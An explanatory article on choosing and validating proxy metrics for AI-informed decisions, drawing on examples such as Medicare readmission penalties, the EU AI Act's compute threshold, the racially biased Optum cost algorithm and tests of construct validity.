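# Using proxy metrics for AI decisions: how to judge what a proxy measures and what it omits

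## What is a proxy metric, and why do AI decisions depend on them?

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure and act on in place of another that they cannot observe, or cannot observe soon or cheaply enough. People used proxies long before AI. The philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*, such as test scores for education, step counts for health, and gross domestic product for welfare. AI makes proxies harder to avoid because developers can train a system only on recorded data, and buyers and regulators mostly compare systems by numbers.

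American hospitals are a well-documented example. Since October 2012 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the US public insurance scheme for older people, has cut its payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often. The stated aim, in CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, is to link payment to the quality of hospital care. But the agency counts only unplanned returns, for any diagnosis, to any acute hospital in the scheme within 30 days of discharge, among patients treated for one of six conditions and procedures that include heart failure, pneumonia and hip or knee replacement. For each of the six, it divides the hospital's predicted readmission rate by the rate expected at an average hospital with similar patients. A predicted rate of 22 per cent against an expected 20 per cent gives an "excess readmission ratio" of 1.1. CMS then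 combines the results into one percentage and deducts it from the hospital's payment for every discharge that year, including discharges for conditions outside the six.

The target (T) here is quality of care, which is what the payment decision is really about. The proxy (P) is the excess readmission ratio. Other authors call the target the construct, the primary outcome, the north star or the true utility.

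A hospital's readmission rate (P) does not always reflect the quality of its care (T). In *Is the Readmission Rate a Valid Quality Indicator?*, Fischer, Lingsma and colleagues (2014) reviewed 102 papers on the measure and estimated that only about 25 per cent of readmissions were avoidable. Some patients return because nobody at home can look after them, while others receive poor care but are never readmitted because they die.

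"Readmission" can be defined in several ways, and each definition is a different proxy. *An econometric approach to aggregating multiple cardiovascular outcomes in German hospitals* also uses readmission, alongside mortality, to stand for hospital quality, but it counts only returns with a heart-related diagnosis and follows patients for 365 days. The longer window picks up more events, but also more of the effects of care after discharge, for which the hospital is not responsible. Someone has to choose which returns to count and for how long. A proxy is deliberate when people make such choices for a named target and write down what the proxy omits, and accidental when they start using a number because it was available.

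Lawyers and fairness researchers also use "proxy" in a different sense, to mean an input that reveals a protected attribute, as a home address may reveal race. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the agency's yearly payment rule, covers both kinds of proxy. The rule adds a sepsis measure to the readmission programme and bars medical residency programmes from selecting trainees by "intentional proxies" for race, sex or age.

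### Two kinds of AI decision

Two kinds of AI decisions involve proxies: decisions about a person that an AI system makes or informs, and people's decisions about whether to train, release, buy or regulate an AI system.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of systems that inform decisions about people. Before a trial, an American judge may see a risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss the court date or commit a new crime, before choosing between release, release with conditions, money bail and detention. More than 60 per cent of the US population lives in places that use such tools. Schools use early-warning systems to find pupils likely to drop out, and Austria built a tool to sort jobseekers for employment programmes. In each case, the institution wants more than a prediction. A school wants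 its pupils to finish, but a list of likely dropouts doesn't in itself help them, so results vary. A data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, while an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested little or no effect.

Liu and colleagues complain that developers benchmark most of these systems for predictive accuracy, while nobody is accountable for whether they do any good in use. Here, predictive accuracy is a proxy used to make a decision about the system itself. Many courts, hospitals and agencies cannot build their own models and buy them from vendors, so they rely on the vendor's reported accuracy (P) as a proxy for performance on their own cases (T). The difference can matter a good deal. When outside researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed hospital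 alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it missed 67 per cent of patients with the condition, while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients.

Regulators have the same difficulty. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but nobody can list all those tasks in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but defends it as a single number that providers can estimate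 fairly easily.

The Act sets a higher threshold at 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below it. Better evidence about T can therefore override P in either direction. Hospitals under the readmission scheme have a narrower remedy, because they get 30 days to review and correct CMS's calculations but cannot change the underlying claims data.

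### Why people settle for a proxy

Often the target outcome arrives too late to guide a decision. If a platform credits a sale to an advertisement up to 60 days afterwards, an experiment on that advertisement has no complete result for two months. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to check its proxies, most heavily for advertising experiments whose outcomes take a long time to mature. Meta decides about 7,000 such experiments a year on an earlier signal.

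Cost is another reason to use a proxy. Somebody has to read a post to judge whether it breaks a platform's rules, and no large platform can pay people to read every post. Human judgement is the target, and a classifier's output is the proxy for it on the posts that no reviewer sees.

A target can also be so rare or noisy that an ordinary-sized experiment will not detect a change in it. Darmon and colleagues list low detectability and low sensitivity among the obstacles at Meta. Suppose that a fraud hits 1 user in 10,000 and a new safeguard halves it. With 100,000 users in each arm of a trial, the team expects 10 cases without the safeguard and 5 with it. The standard deviation of that difference is about √(10 + 5) ≈ 3.9, so the expected drop is only 1.3 standard deviations, too small to distinguish reliably from chance. If the team instead counts reports of suspicious messages, which come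 from 1 user in 100, a halving takes the count from 1,000 to 500, a difference of about 13 standard deviations. The team can see that effect clearly, provided that reports fall when fraud falls.

Some targets cannot be observed at all. Fischer and colleagues found no gold standard for quality of care in the literature. *Social Data*, a survey of pitfalls in research on data from online platforms, gives the example of a search engine whose effectiveness researchers might judge by the click-through rate on its results page. The researchers cannot observe users' satisfaction itself, and two metrics meant to measure it can disagree.

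The reason for using a proxy affects how well people can check it later. When the real outcome is delayed, expensive to label or rare, analysts can in some cases eventually compare the proxy with it by waiting, paying for a sample of human labels or pooling many trials. Such comparisons led Meta's teams to reject every candidate proxy in two of the six applications that Darmon and colleagues detail. For quality of care, analysts can compare a proxy only with other partial measures, because no definitive measure exists.

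### How a proxy relates to its target

Neth distinguishes three relations. Suppose that T depends on n features of the world, s₁ to sₙ. A *subset proxy* depends on only k of them, where k < n. Neth's example is a university department that wants good research and counts publications. The number of papers is part of research success, but so are their significance and originality, which the department doesn't measure. His formal argument that maximising a proxy eventually does harm starts from subset proxies.

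A proxy can include every feature but combine them too simply. Suppose an option's true value is T = αx + βy, where the weights α and β express how much each feature matters. If nobody knows the weights, the plain sum P = x + y is an obvious proxy. Suppose the true weights are 3 and 1. An option with x = 2 and y = 5 has T = 11 and P = 7. A second option with x = 4 and y = 2 has T = 14 and P = 6. The proxy favours the first option, although the second is better.

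The loosest relation is correlation, where P shares no features with T but people use it because they believe the two move together. Training compute is an example, since models that take more arithmetic operations to train tend to be more capable when developers train them on broad data. This tendency fails in one of the Commission's examples, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech. The model meets the numerical criterion, but the Commission would not treat it as a general-purpose model because it does only one narrow task.

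A proxy can be of more than one type. Readmission is partly a subset proxy, since a complication that brings the patient back is part of what went wrong. It is also partly a correlated proxy, since many returns have nothing to do with the ward, and the rate is useful only if the other returns make it rise and fall with the quality of care. Asking which relation someone has in mind still helps, because people who look only for features the proxy omits won't find one that it weights wrongly.

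### Label, score and objective

The same P can do different jobs, and evidence that suits one job may be worthless for another.

A *label* is what a model learns to predict. *Predicting All-Cause Hospital Readmissions from Medical Claims Data of Hospitalised Patients* (2025) sets out to build models that identify patients at high risk of return, so that hospitals can direct preventive help to them. The proxy is still readmission, but the hospital now wants to know which patients its help would keep at home. Evidence for a label has to concern individual cases, and published estimates of how many readmissions are avoidable differ widely. The paper's introduction puts the share at almost 76 per cent, given better care before and after discharge, while Fischer and colleagues put it at 25 per cent. Even if a model predicted readmission perfectly, help might have prevented 76 of every 100 returns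 it flagged, or only 25. Some of the gap may arise because the higher figure includes care after discharge, and Fischer and colleagues warn that judging whether a readmission was avoidable is subjective. Their figure deserves more weight because it comes from a systematic review, while the other comes from an opening remark. But even at 76 per cent, about a quarter of the positive labels would be wrong for the hospital's purpose.

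A *score* is a measure used to compare or judge things, such as hospitals by their excess readmission ratio or AI models by their compute or test results. Errors about individuals matter less here because they can cancel. Darmon and colleagues note that a noisy but unbiased proxy may give reliable aggregates, while a proxy that is accurate on average can still mislead if its errors correlate with what is being compared. The readmission ratio could mislead in this way about a hospital whose patients are poorer or sicker than its rivals' patients. CMS adjusts for differences between patients, but the statistical models available for this were weak when Fischer and colleagues examined them. In one review of 30 models, almost all the studies found a c-statistic below 0.70. The c-statistic is the chance that a model ranks a patient who returns above one who does not, so a coin toss would score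 0.5. One later model reached 0.80.

An *objective* is a metric that a person or a training process tries to raise or lower. Agreement between P and T in past records is not enough to justify using P as an objective, because the records may come from a time when nobody was trying to change P. The evidence has to show that T improves when people act to improve P. Hospital readmission rates became an objective after CMS began publishing them for heart failure, pneumonia and heart attack in 2009 and tied payments to them in 2012. Teymourifar (2026), in *Technological advancements and the use of key performance indicators in hospital management*, credits the payment scheme with fewer readmissions and adds that researchers have associated it with higher mortality among heart-failure patients. That association does not prove that the payments caused the deaths. But a hospital can lower its readmission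 rate by treating people better or by being slower to readmit them, and nobody can tell from the rate alone which it did.

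## What separates a deliberate proxy from an accidental one?

People who choose a proxy deliberately name its target, list what it omits, and write down which decisions it may inform and how to check it. An accidental proxy may have been inherited, easy to predict, or simply available, but nobody judged whether it was a sound substitute for the target. "Deliberate" and "accidental" have no agreed technical meaning. Here they describe how people came to rely on a number, so the same number can be a deliberate proxy in one office and an accidental one in another.

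A deliberate proxy needs a list of its gaps as well as a named target. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, recalls that Google used hours spent watching YouTube as a sign of how happy people were with the videos, and explained its reasoning on its blog. But Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, says the metric encouraged conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that other media are lying keep watching. A list of the metric's gaps would have had to include people who watch more without being better off.

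Some accidental proxies are hard to notice because people call them by the target's name. Thomas describes a study of what in a patient's medical record best predicts a stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, including accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, made no sense as risk factors. The researchers had data on who had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, not on strokes themselves, and their model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care. Anyone who treats that billing code as a record of who had a stroke is using a proxy without knowing it.

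### The proxy record

A proxy record is a short written statement that makes a proxy deliberate. It has six items. Suppose that a company puts a chatbot on its support desk and judges it by the share of tickets that customers do not reopen within seven days. The company is invented, but its record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The customer's problem is solved. |
| Reason | Staff cannot ask every customer, and the ticket system logs reopenings within a week at no extra cost. |
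| Gaps | Customers who give up, phone instead or leave; faults that return after day seven; customers who reopen a solved ticket to ask something new. |
| Permitted uses | Spotting a sudden drop after a software update. Not comparing the chatbot with human staff, paying the vendor or training the chatbot. |
| Check | Each month, staff phone 200 randomly chosen customers whose tickets stayed closed and ask whether the problem is solved. |
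| Stopping condition | If clearly more than 15 per cent say no, managers stop using the rate until they know why. |

The target has to make sense without the proxy. If the company had written "a low reopening rate" as its target, nothing could count as a gap between the proxy and the target.

The gaps are omission and contamination. The rate omits the problems of customers who give up, and it is contaminated by customers who reopen a ticket to ask something new, which lowers the rate although the chatbot solved their original problem. Suppose the chatbot handles 1,000 tickets and customers reopen 100, so P is 90 per cent. Staff phone 200 of the customers whose tickets stayed closed and find that 50 of them (25 per cent) still have the problem, which implies about 225 hidden failures among the 900 closed tickets. If 20 of the 100 reopened tickets were new questions, the chatbot solved about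 675 + 20 = 695 problems, so T is about 69.5 per cent.

These figures also explain the ban on comparing the chatbot with human staff. Suppose customers reopen 15 per cent of the tickets that staff handle, but only 10 per cent of those that stay closed hide a failure. The staff then solve at least 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5 per cent of problems. The reopening rate ranks the chatbot first, because 90 per cent of its tickets stay closed compared with 85 per cent for the staff, although the staff solve more problems. Paying the vendor by this rate would be worse, because the vendor could improve it by making the "reopen" button harder to find.

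With 200 calls, the margin of error on the 25 per cent is about 6 points either way. Even the low end, about 19 per cent, is above 15 per cent, so the managers have to stop using the rate. Without a record, the same number might appear on the ticket software's dashboard, and a manager might cite 90 against 85 as grounds for replacing the staff.

### Health cost in place of health need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm for this. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) named Optum as its seller.

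The health systems want to find the patients who would benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. Developers therefore set out to predict need, but they used cost as the label in this algorithm. It predicted each patient's total medical spending for the next year from one year's insurance claims, without using race.

The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital, for 2013 to 2015. The hospital's system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. If the score reflected need equally well in both groups, Black and White patients with the same score would be equally ill on average:

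E[T | R, Black] = E[T | R, White]

Nobody can measure health need completely, so the researchers mainly counted active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 among White patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

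Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap. They repeatedly swapped a White patient above the cut-off for a Black patient below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Checking the algorithm's predictions against its own label, cost, would have missed all this, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). The problem was using cost as a proxy for need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average, although everyone in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' treatment of Black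 patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will underrate Black patients' needs.

To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, and the share of those patients who were Black.

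| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the top row of the table to the bottom. A buyer who compared only the models' accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the label, because all three seem to predict all three outcomes reasonably well. The table also weakens the financial case for predicting total cost. Care programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on chronic conditions captured almost as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total cost (18.2 against 18.7 per cent).

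Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who entered the programme. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9 per cent.

This proxy seems more accidental than deliberate, though that is open to dispute. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, because the programmes aim partly to save money and the whole industry predicted cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, and researchers had known for at least two decades that health spending was lower for Black patients with the same needs. That fact belonged in the "gaps" entry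 of a proxy record. On the published evidence, the industry inherited cost as a convenient label and tested how well models predicted it without testing how well it represented need.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The test used existing records rather than results from patients enrolled under the new label.

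New York's financial services and health departments also reacted, sending a letter to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, in 2019, according to a news report listed in the AI Incident Database. In 2020 the actuarial firm Milliman used the study's definition of racial bias to test its own risk models. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped AI manufacturers would run basic audits before a product "touches a real patient".

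### Why easy-to-predict targets attract people

Cost was easy to obtain and models could predict it well. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment on how far predictability sways people when they choose a label.

The participants were 48 science and engineering students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. Each played a data scientist at a university during the COVID-19 pandemic who wants to find and help students with mental health problems, or students whose grades are slipping. The survey data contained neither target, but they did contain ten yes-or-no answers that might serve as a proxy. For mental health, these ranged from "frequently feel worried about mental health" to "frequently washing hands". A participant could pick one answer or join two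 with "or", which gives 10 + 45 = 55 possible proxies. For each one, the software immediately trained a model and reported its sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the model finds.

Each student did two tasks under two of four conditions, so 24 students worked under each condition. In the baseline condition, the software recommended nothing. In the other three, it ranked the proxies by sensitivity, relevance to the target, or both. A language model estimated relevance from how similar the proxy's description was in meaning to the target's.

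Students without recommendations began with relevant proxies but drifted towards ones that gave high sensitivity. Their final choices were much less relevant than those of students who saw both rankings combined (Hedges' g = 1.16). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Students who saw proxies ranked by sensitivity also chose less relevant ones than students with the combined ranking (g = 1.34), and their models were more sensitive (g = 1.13). Yet students in every condition rated their final choice "moderately relevant" on average, so they do not seem to have noticed the drift.

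The relevance figures somewhat overstate the software's benefit, because students in two conditions could see the score that the researchers later used to grade their choices. When Guo and colleagues instead graded the choices by the students' own judgements of relevance, the gap between the sensitivity ranking and the combined ranking shrank to 0.84, and the gap between the baseline and the combined ranking shrank to 0.75, which could be chance (p = 0.066). The researchers had also picked or relabelled the survey answers so that the relevant ones were hard to predict. The experiment therefore shows what students do when relevance and sensitivity conflict, but not how often the two conflict in practice or whether experienced professionals would drift as far from relevance.

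Sensitivity was visible but relevance was not, and better software cannot change that. A rule g turns the recorded answers U into a proxy, P = g(U), and a model f then predicts P from other facts X about the student. Anyone with the data can score f, because each row contains both X and P. Scoring g would require comparing P with the target T, which no row contains.

Suppose one model finds 77 per cent of frequent hand-washers and another finds 59 per cent of students who often worry about their mental health. (These are the highest and lowest sensitivities among the mental health answers in the experiment.) Suppose also that each model wrongly flags 20 per cent of everyone else, and that half of all distressed students wash their hands often while 90 per cent of them worry often. If distress affects the flags only through these answers, the hand-washing model finds 0.5 × 77 + 0.5 × 20 =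 48.5 per cent of distressed students. The worry model finds 0.9 × 59 + 0.1 × 20 = 55.1 per cent, so it is better at finding distressed students despite its lower sensitivity. This result depends on the overlaps of 50 and 90 per cent, which can't be estimated from the survey and have to come from knowledge of the subject or from validity tests that use other data.

### Proxies that a model adopts by itself

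Developers know which label they trained on, but a language model that ranks people from a description may rely on details that nobody chose. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, measured this in four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra. They use "proxy" in the legal sense, for an input that tracks a protected attribute. But a model that ranks patients by such an input is also using it as a proxy for medical need, which no developer approved.

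In the main test, each model saw two simulated patients and chose which one to treat first. Twelve numbers described each patient. Eight determined the patient's true risk, while the other four differed between two hidden groups but did not affect risk. The prompt also gave 80 example patients with their risk scores, which a careful reader could use to work out which numbers mattered. Wu and Xiao then replaced one patient's four irrelevant numbers with the values the same patient would have had in the other group, and recorded how often the model's choice changed.

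It should not have changed. A Bayesian linear regression, an ordinary statistical method, showed no average change when fitted to the same 80 examples. The language models shifted by 21 percentage points (Sonnet), 24 (DeepSeek), 25 (Qwen) and 29 (GPT).

Wu and Xiao then made the four numbers more informative in steps, until the regression's reliance on them had risen from 0 to 23 points. If a model weighed the evidence as the regression does, its reliance would have risen point for point with the regression's, giving a slope of 1. The pooled slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, and a repeated measurement of GPT gave 0.28. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the numbers were worthless and 21 at the last step, when 23 was about right, so it came close there only by coincidence.

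Part of the cause is how the numbers look. When Wu and Xiao replaced the irrelevant numbers with ordered labels, "level 1" to "level 4", three of the models relied on them more than on arbitrary two-letter codes with the same information, by 16.7 points for Qwen, 10.1 for Sonnet and 5.3 for GPT. DeepSeek's difference of 5.6 points was in the same direction but could be due to chance. The models seem to treat a higher level as a sign of greater need.

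The problem does not arise with every field. When Wu and Xiao swapped unordered categories in real hospital records, such as the patient's insurer, Sonnet's choices barely changed. But in a variant where a switch from private insurance to Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, justified a shift of 10.4 points, Sonnet's choices shifted by 40.3 points. Accuracy is a poor guide to reliance. In one condition, models whose accuracy differed by about two points differed in reliance by 16.7 points.

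A company cannot list a proxy it does not know about, so anyone who lets a language model rank people has to look for accidental proxies. Wu and Xiao suggest an easy test: replace an ordered field with unordered codes and check whether the model relies on it less. They would start with fields whose values often differ between social groups, such as income bands, credit tiers and neighbourhood deprivation scores.

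### Objections to the distinction

A deliberately chosen proxy can still be invalid. In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), Cofone and Strandburg argue that people who design decision systems act on the public's behalf but may shape a proxy to serve their own interests. For example, a chatbot vendor who knows that most failed refunds come to light on day ten might propose a seven-day window to exclude them. A proxy record would not prevent this, since the vendor could omit the refunds from it, but it would commit the vendor to a claim that other people can test.

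Cofone and Strandburg would look at the pattern of errors. If a proxy makes far more errors of one kind than the other, or is less accurate for some social groups, they would presume that its designer owes the public more disclosure, unless the designer can show otherwise. In the support-desk example, the reopening rate counts 225 failures as successes and only 20 successes as failures. Nearly all its errors make the chatbot look better, which is a good reason to ask who chose the metric.

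An inherited proxy can also be a good one. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias using a count of chronic conditions, which medical researchers had long used and which made a better label than cost. The count differs from the cost label because the researchers compared it with other evidence, including blood tests, before they relied on it. An accidental proxy may turn out to be excellent, but its users have no grounds for saying so until somebody makes such a comparison. The count still misses undiagnosed illness, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to receive a diagnosis, as in the stroke study. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true gap in health is larger than the one the researchers reported.

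The most troubling objection is that a deliberate proxy can become accidental, with no change to the number or its definition, because people forget what they wrote. In *How proxies fail*, a post on her blog mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2013) describes a typical course of events. Thoughtful people pick a metric, discuss its flaws in detail and find that it works fairly well. Then they forget the flaws, or they leave and their successors never discuss them. Before long everyone treats the metric as the thing it was meant to measure, not least because their pay depends on it.

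O'Neil gives no data for this observation, but the experiment by Guo and colleagues makes it plausible. Their students had just heard why relevance matters, and those without recommendations still drifted away from it during a task of at most 15 minutes. O'Neil's remedy, which she calls a guess, is to keep several measures side by side and remember what is wrong with each. Thomas also recommends using several metrics, and adds that domain experts and the people most affected should stay closely involved. She writes that most teachers could have predicted the harm from judging them mainly by test scores.

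Several metrics can become outdated at once, though, if nobody rereads the caveats. The last two items of the proxy record are meant to prevent this. A new manager at the support desk may never open the document, but the monthly calls are scheduled on somebody's calendar, and if the result is above 15 per cent, the company has to discuss what the reopening rate omits. If the calls stop, the company should treat the rate as an accidental proxy again, however careful the original record was.

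## How can you tell what a proxy measures?

You can find out what a number measures by listing every event that must happen before it changes. For a support ticket to count as reopened, the customer has to notice the problem is still there, believe the support desk can fix it, find the "reopen" button and press it within seven days. Only the first event depends directly on whether the chatbot solved the problem. The rest depend on the customer's patience, the design of the page and the choice of seven days.

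### The events behind a stroke record

The stroke study that Thomas describes is Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017). They analysed 177,825 visits to one academic hospital's emergency department, using logistic regression to estimate how much each fact about a patient raised or lowered the odds of a billing code or doctor's note for stroke. Such a record exists only if someone recognises the symptoms, the patient reaches a hospital alive, a doctor suspects a stroke and orders tests, and someone enters the diagnosis.

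Small differences at each step add up. Suppose 100 frequent patients and 100 people who rarely see a doctor all have strokes. If 95 per cent of the first group reach hospital, doctors test 95 per cent of those and enter the right code for 95 per cent of those they test, the records show 86 strokes. If the shares in the second group are 70, 80 and 90 per cent, the records show 50. A model trained on these records would wrongly associate frequent doctor visits with more strokes.

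The table gives some of the study's results. A positive coefficient means higher odds, and one smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| In the patient's history | Coefficient for recorded stroke (standard error) | Coefficient for death within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.302 (0.012) | 0.041 |
| Accidental injury | 0.285 (0.095) | 0.007 |
| Colon cancer screening | 0.242 (0.178) | −0.475 |
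| Abnormal breast finding | 0.224 (0.092) | 0.162 |
| Sinusitis | 0.220 (0.155) | 0.056 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.218 (0.029) | −0.017 |

An accidental injury raises the odds of a recorded stroke almost as much as an earlier stroke does. But the evidence from colon cancer screening and sinusitis is weaker than Thomas's retelling suggests, because their coefficients are only about 1.4 times their standard errors. The case that the model picks out heavy users of health care therefore rests mainly on injuries and breast findings.

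As a check, the last column uses death as the outcome, because hospitals are less likely to misrecord it. The coefficient for injury falls almost to zero, and the one for colon cancer screening turns negative, which would happen if people who go for screening look after their health. But the coefficient for an earlier stroke also falls, from 0.302 to 0.041, although an earlier stroke is a real risk factor. People die of many things besides strokes, so a fall in this column doesn't by itself show that a predictor is false.

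Mullainathan and Obermeyer stress that health data measure both outcomes and predictors imperfectly. A breast lump used as a predictor, like a stroke used as the label, enters the record only if a doctor examines the patient.

It also helps to ask whether the number could change while the target stays the same. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give an example from Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month period that started when the person applied. Someone with a salary of £1,000 a month, paid on 30 March and 29 April, could receive both payments in one period. The system would then record an income of £2,000 and cut the next benefit payment. A list of events that could change the recorded income would have included two paydays falling in one period, which doesn't affect how much anyone earns.

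### Why a good correlation is not enough

If some measure of the target exists, the obvious check is how closely the proxy correlates with it. Jacobs and Wallach start from the simplest model of measurement, in which a measured value equals the true value plus a random error. If someone measures a person's height many times with an accurate ruler, the errors cancel and the average approaches the true height. But errors aren't always random. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would not remove that difference.

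A second term in the model can represent such errors:

P = aT + bC + noise

Here C is a contaminant, something other than the target that affects the proxy, and the weights a and b are the strengths of the effects of T and C. Suppose that T and C are independent, that P, T and C each have a variance of 1, and that a = b = 0.6. The target then accounts for 0.6² = 0.36 of the proxy's variance, the contaminant for another 0.36 and noise for the remaining 0.28. The proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with both the target and the contaminant. An analyst who calculated only the correlation with T could report that P is a fairly good proxy for T without noticing that it is an equally good proxy for C.

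A second proxy might have the same weight on the target, a = 0.6, but no contamination, so that noise makes up the other 0.64 of its variance. It also correlates 0.6 with the target, yet it behaves very differently:

| | Contaminated proxy | Noisy proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with the contaminant | 0.60 | 0 |
| Correlation between two measurements of the same cases | 0.72 | 0.36 |
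| Correlation with the target after averaging ten measurements | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Average gap between two groups with equal T, one standard deviation apart in C | 0.60 | 0 |

More measurement cures noise but not contamination. However many measurements the analyst averages, the contaminated proxy's correlation with the target never rises above 0.71.

### Turning construct validity into tests

Psychologists developed a fuller set of checks for traits, such as personality, that can't be observed directly. A measure has *construct validity* to the extent that it measures what its users claim it measures. Jacobs and Wallach brought the idea to research on fairness in computer systems. They treat validity as a matter of degree that must be supported by several kinds of evidence, and they distinguish it from reliability, which means getting the same result when the measurement is repeated.

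To test reliability, an evaluator can measure the same cases twice over a period in which the target should not have changed. Value-added models, which many American school districts use, rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach cite a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, in which Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. One teacher's scores can't show how reliable the ratings are overall, but a district could correlate all its teachers' scores from one year to the next. The makers of Universal Credit could have run a similar test by shifting the start of the one-month period and checking whether anyone's recorded income changed.

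A proxy that passes this test may still measure the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, points out that an evaluation can give the same score every time while covering too little of what it is meant to measure. Contamination can also make a proxy look more reliable. In the table above, two measurements with the contaminated proxy correlate at 0.72, compared with 0.36 for the noisy proxy, because the contaminant is the same both times.

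*Content validity* concerns what goes into the proxy. You can check it by listing the parts of the target beside the ingredients of the proxy and matching them. Any part of the target left unmatched is an omission, and any leftover ingredient may be a contaminant. For example, income as a proxy for a person's social and economic position omits wealth, education and occupation, so it ranks a wealthy artist with low earnings too low.

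Filling in the first column requires agreement on what the target means. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, set off a long argument about what counts as fair. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that Black and White defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend. Later papers proved that a score like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides had different ideas of fairness, so better measurement could not have settled the dispute.

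*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same target. A school district could compare value-added scores with classroom observations and parents' opinions. Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in O'Neil's book, received a low score although her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents thought highly of her. However, the comparison is only as good as the other measures. COMPAS counts any new arrest within two years as reoffending, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. It would probably agree with other scores that rely on arrests, but those scores have the same flaw. In the model above, two proxies with no link to the target but a weight of 0.85 on the same contaminant would correlate at 0.72, as closely as two measurements with a proxy that is half right.

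Analysts can test *discriminant validity* by listing the likely contaminants and correlating the proxy with each one. Even an uncontaminated proxy can correlate with a contaminant if the target does. For example, if T and C correlate at 0.5, a proxy with a = 0.6 and no contamination will correlate at 0.3 with C. Jacobs and Wallach would expect a sound measure of social and economic position in the United States to correlate with race, because of past and present inequality, and would distrust one that didn't. Analysts should therefore write down the correlation they expect before they look.

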